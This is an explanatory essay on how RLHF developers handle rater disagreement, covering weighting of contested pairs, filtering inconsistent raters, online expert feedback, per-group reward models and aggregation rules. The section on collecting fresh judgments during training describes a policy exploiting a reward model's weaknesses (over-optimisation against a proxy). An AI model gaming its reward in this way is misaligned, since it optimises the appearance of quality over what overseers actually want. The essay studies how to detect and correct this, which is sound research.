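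The study is old and covers one task, and its held-out pairs were selected at random, which favours training sets with a similar range of agreement. It is still a good reason not to discard every contested pair, and RGPO provides some newer support. With the scaling constant set to 1, RGPO's formula gives a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters about 58% of the weight of a unanimous vote. When Huang and colleagues used unscaled weights, which are close to zero for a 3–2 vote, the model did no better on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 than with ordinary DPO. The smaller weights also shrank the updates overall, which may explain part of that result.

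There is a better case for filtering out unreliable answers than for filtering out disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes removing or down-weighting raters who contradict themselves and questions whose answers change with the wording. This protects minority views that other filters would remove, because a rater who disagrees with everyone but answers consistently stays in the data. A rater who scores the same reply 10, 50 and 100 when asked repeatedly would be removed or down-weighted. The developer has to pay for the repeated questions, and the method has not yet been shown to produce a better model.

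Filters that use reward models instead of people are cheaper, but their quality varies greatly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two strong reward models together to decide which preference labels to keep and which to reverse. People agreed with 86% of the labels the models kept and 92% of their reversals. With one older reward model, the figures were only 69% and 57%, so many of its reversals made the data worse.

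A developer can also keep contested pairs but train the reward model to be less certain about them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-70B judge each training pair ten times. They then trained the reward model to give the preferred answer an extra lead that depended on how one-sided the judgments were. The extra lead was one point for a 10–0 split, 0.8 for 9–1, and zero for 5–5.

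Three people estimated how ten users would vote on each of 150 test pairs. The correlation between their estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer. The test is small, and both the extra leads and the targets are guesses about how a population would vote. The distributional reward models described earlier can learn the spread directly where real votes exist.

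### Collecting fresh judgments during training

When a policy learns to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, expert judgments of its earlier answers may not reveal the problem. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, therefore train in rounds. They optimise the policy against a proxy for the expert, collect expert feedback on the policy's latest answers, update the proxy and repeat. In one version, the expert scores the policy's answers every 50 steps, and they update the proxy when those scores begin to fall.

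The proxy is useful as long as it pushes the policy towards answers that the expert would also favour. For a small update, the expected change in the expert's score is roughly

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\;\approx\;\eta\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,A_{\text{proxy}}\times A_{\text{expert}}\,]$$

where η is the step size and each A is an answer's advantage. Suppose the proxy gives four stories advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the expert scores them 70, 60, 50 and 60. Relative to their average, the expert's scores are +10, 0, −10 and 0. The average product is +5, so the update should help. If the expert had scored the stories 50, 60, 70 and 60, it would be −5 and the same update should do harm.

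This is only a rule of thumb, because in later rounds the expert's score sometimes fell even though the correlation was positive. Measuring the correlation precisely also takes about 1,000 expert judgments, and the researchers found that over-optimisation was hard to reverse. The regular checks, which use about 100 judgments each, are therefore an important part of the method.

Ye and Benton tested two tasks without clear right answers. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the experiment plans. The table shows how much of that improvement the methods using fewer expert judgments recovered.

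| Reward used in training | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without expert feedback, stopped before it did harm | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with a rubric based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

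For the research plans, updating the rubric was no better than using the original proxy. Fine-tuning worked well on both tasks, and the expert's written comments made a large difference. A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores went wrong within 200 steps in every round. With the same amount of data, a proxy trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores.

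Even with the savings, human experts would still have a lot of work to do. The fine-tuned version that needs the fewest written assessments requires about 3,000 before training starts and 1,500 more in each round. GDPval's experts needed roughly an hour for one comparison. If each assessment took that long, the first batch would take about 3,000 hours. The experiments used one or two runs per method.

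More importantly, each task had a single AI expert. Its scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points, but the feedback never mixed experts with different standards. In a project with several human experts, fresh feedback could come from someone who disagrees with the previous expert, and each update would fit the proxy to a different standard. This remedy can correct a proxy that has drifted from a standard only if the experts already agree on that standard.

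### When people want different things

If two groups of raters have lasting and incompatible standards, a developer can train a separate reward model for each. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 60 simulated raters and 971 comparisons. One group of raters preferred concise answers, another detailed answers and a third technical answers. A single reward model predicted only 46.9% of their choices, slightly worse than chance. Sorting the raters' preferences into three clusters and training a simple reward model for each raised accuracy to 67.9%. The difference between the best- and worst-served clusters fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

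The simulation nearly guarantees an improvement of this kind because its three groups were programmed to want different things. The study didn't use the rewards to train a language model. It also describes two of the clusters as minorities, although the three simulated groups were the same size. It illustrates how averaging can fail several groups at once, but not how large the problem is among real users.

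Separate rewards work best when each user can have a different answer. Someone who likes short replies can get them without affecting anyone else. But when all users must share one policy, such as a rule about dangerous requests, the developer has to combine the rewards. The result can depend on the rule, as in this invented example:

| Answer | Score from larger group (70%) | Score from smaller group (30%) | Average over people | Average over groups | Lower of the two scores |
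|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.76** | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Answer with a warning | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.73 | **0.75** | **0.7** |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.0 |

Counting every person equally favours the direct answer. Counting the groups equally, or protecting whichever group is worse off, favours the warning.

These calculations also assume that the two groups' scores are on the same scale, which ordinary comparisons don't establish. Adding ten points to all of the smaller group's scores wouldn't change its Bradley–Terry model's predictions. But the larger group would then have the lower score for every answer, so the rule that protects the worse-off group would choose the direct answer. Averaging also gives more influence to a group that chooses more consistently, because its score gaps are larger.

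### Asking the user, or presenting both views

Some apparent conflicts disappear once the model knows what the user needs. A tutorial from OpenAI (2025) shows developers how to reward a model for seeking missing information, using a HealthBench criterion that GPT-4.1 had met in only 9 of 53 cases. When one user asked what to do about a groin pull from dancing, the model gave general advice and asked whether the user wanted some stretches. It didn't ask how severe the pain was or whether the user could walk, though the answers would have done more to determine the right advice.

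The tutorial trains on only 12 examples, so it shows how to apply the technique but not how well it works. But the technique does address missing context, which often caused HealthBench's physicians to disagree.

Questions also take up the user's time, so a reward for asking needs a limit. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if the model interprets the request correctly and 0.2 if it doesn't, and asking a clarifying question first subtracts 0.1. If the model is 70% sure of its interpretation, answering directly is worth 0.76 on average, while asking first is worth 0.9. At 95%, answering directly is worth 0.96, so asking is the worse choice. Asking is better only when the model is less than 87.5% sure. A criterion that rewards every question would teach the model to ask even when the user's meaning is obvious.

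On a disputed moral or political question, the model can present the main positions and the reasons for each. Raters on both sides may accept such an answer. But presenting both views would mislead users if one side is mistaken, as with the claim that muscle turns into fat. It also can't resolve a conflict over whether to provide dangerous instructions, because explaining both positions amounts to refusing.

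### Someone still has to choose the rule

All of these remedies require someone to make choices that the raters' votes can't settle, such as which experts have to agree, how to group raters, and when a disagreement counts as an error. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their own method follows the majority and leaves open how to represent minorities fairly. They suggest that personalisation or models for particular communities may work better than a single model for everyone, but someone would still have to decide which differences each model may reflect.

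Despite this objection, developers have reason to prefer some methods over others. When raters disagree about values, a developer can write down a rule before training and test whether the model follows it. People who disagree with the rule can then challenge it openly, which they couldn't do if the outcome depended on who happened to rate the answers.
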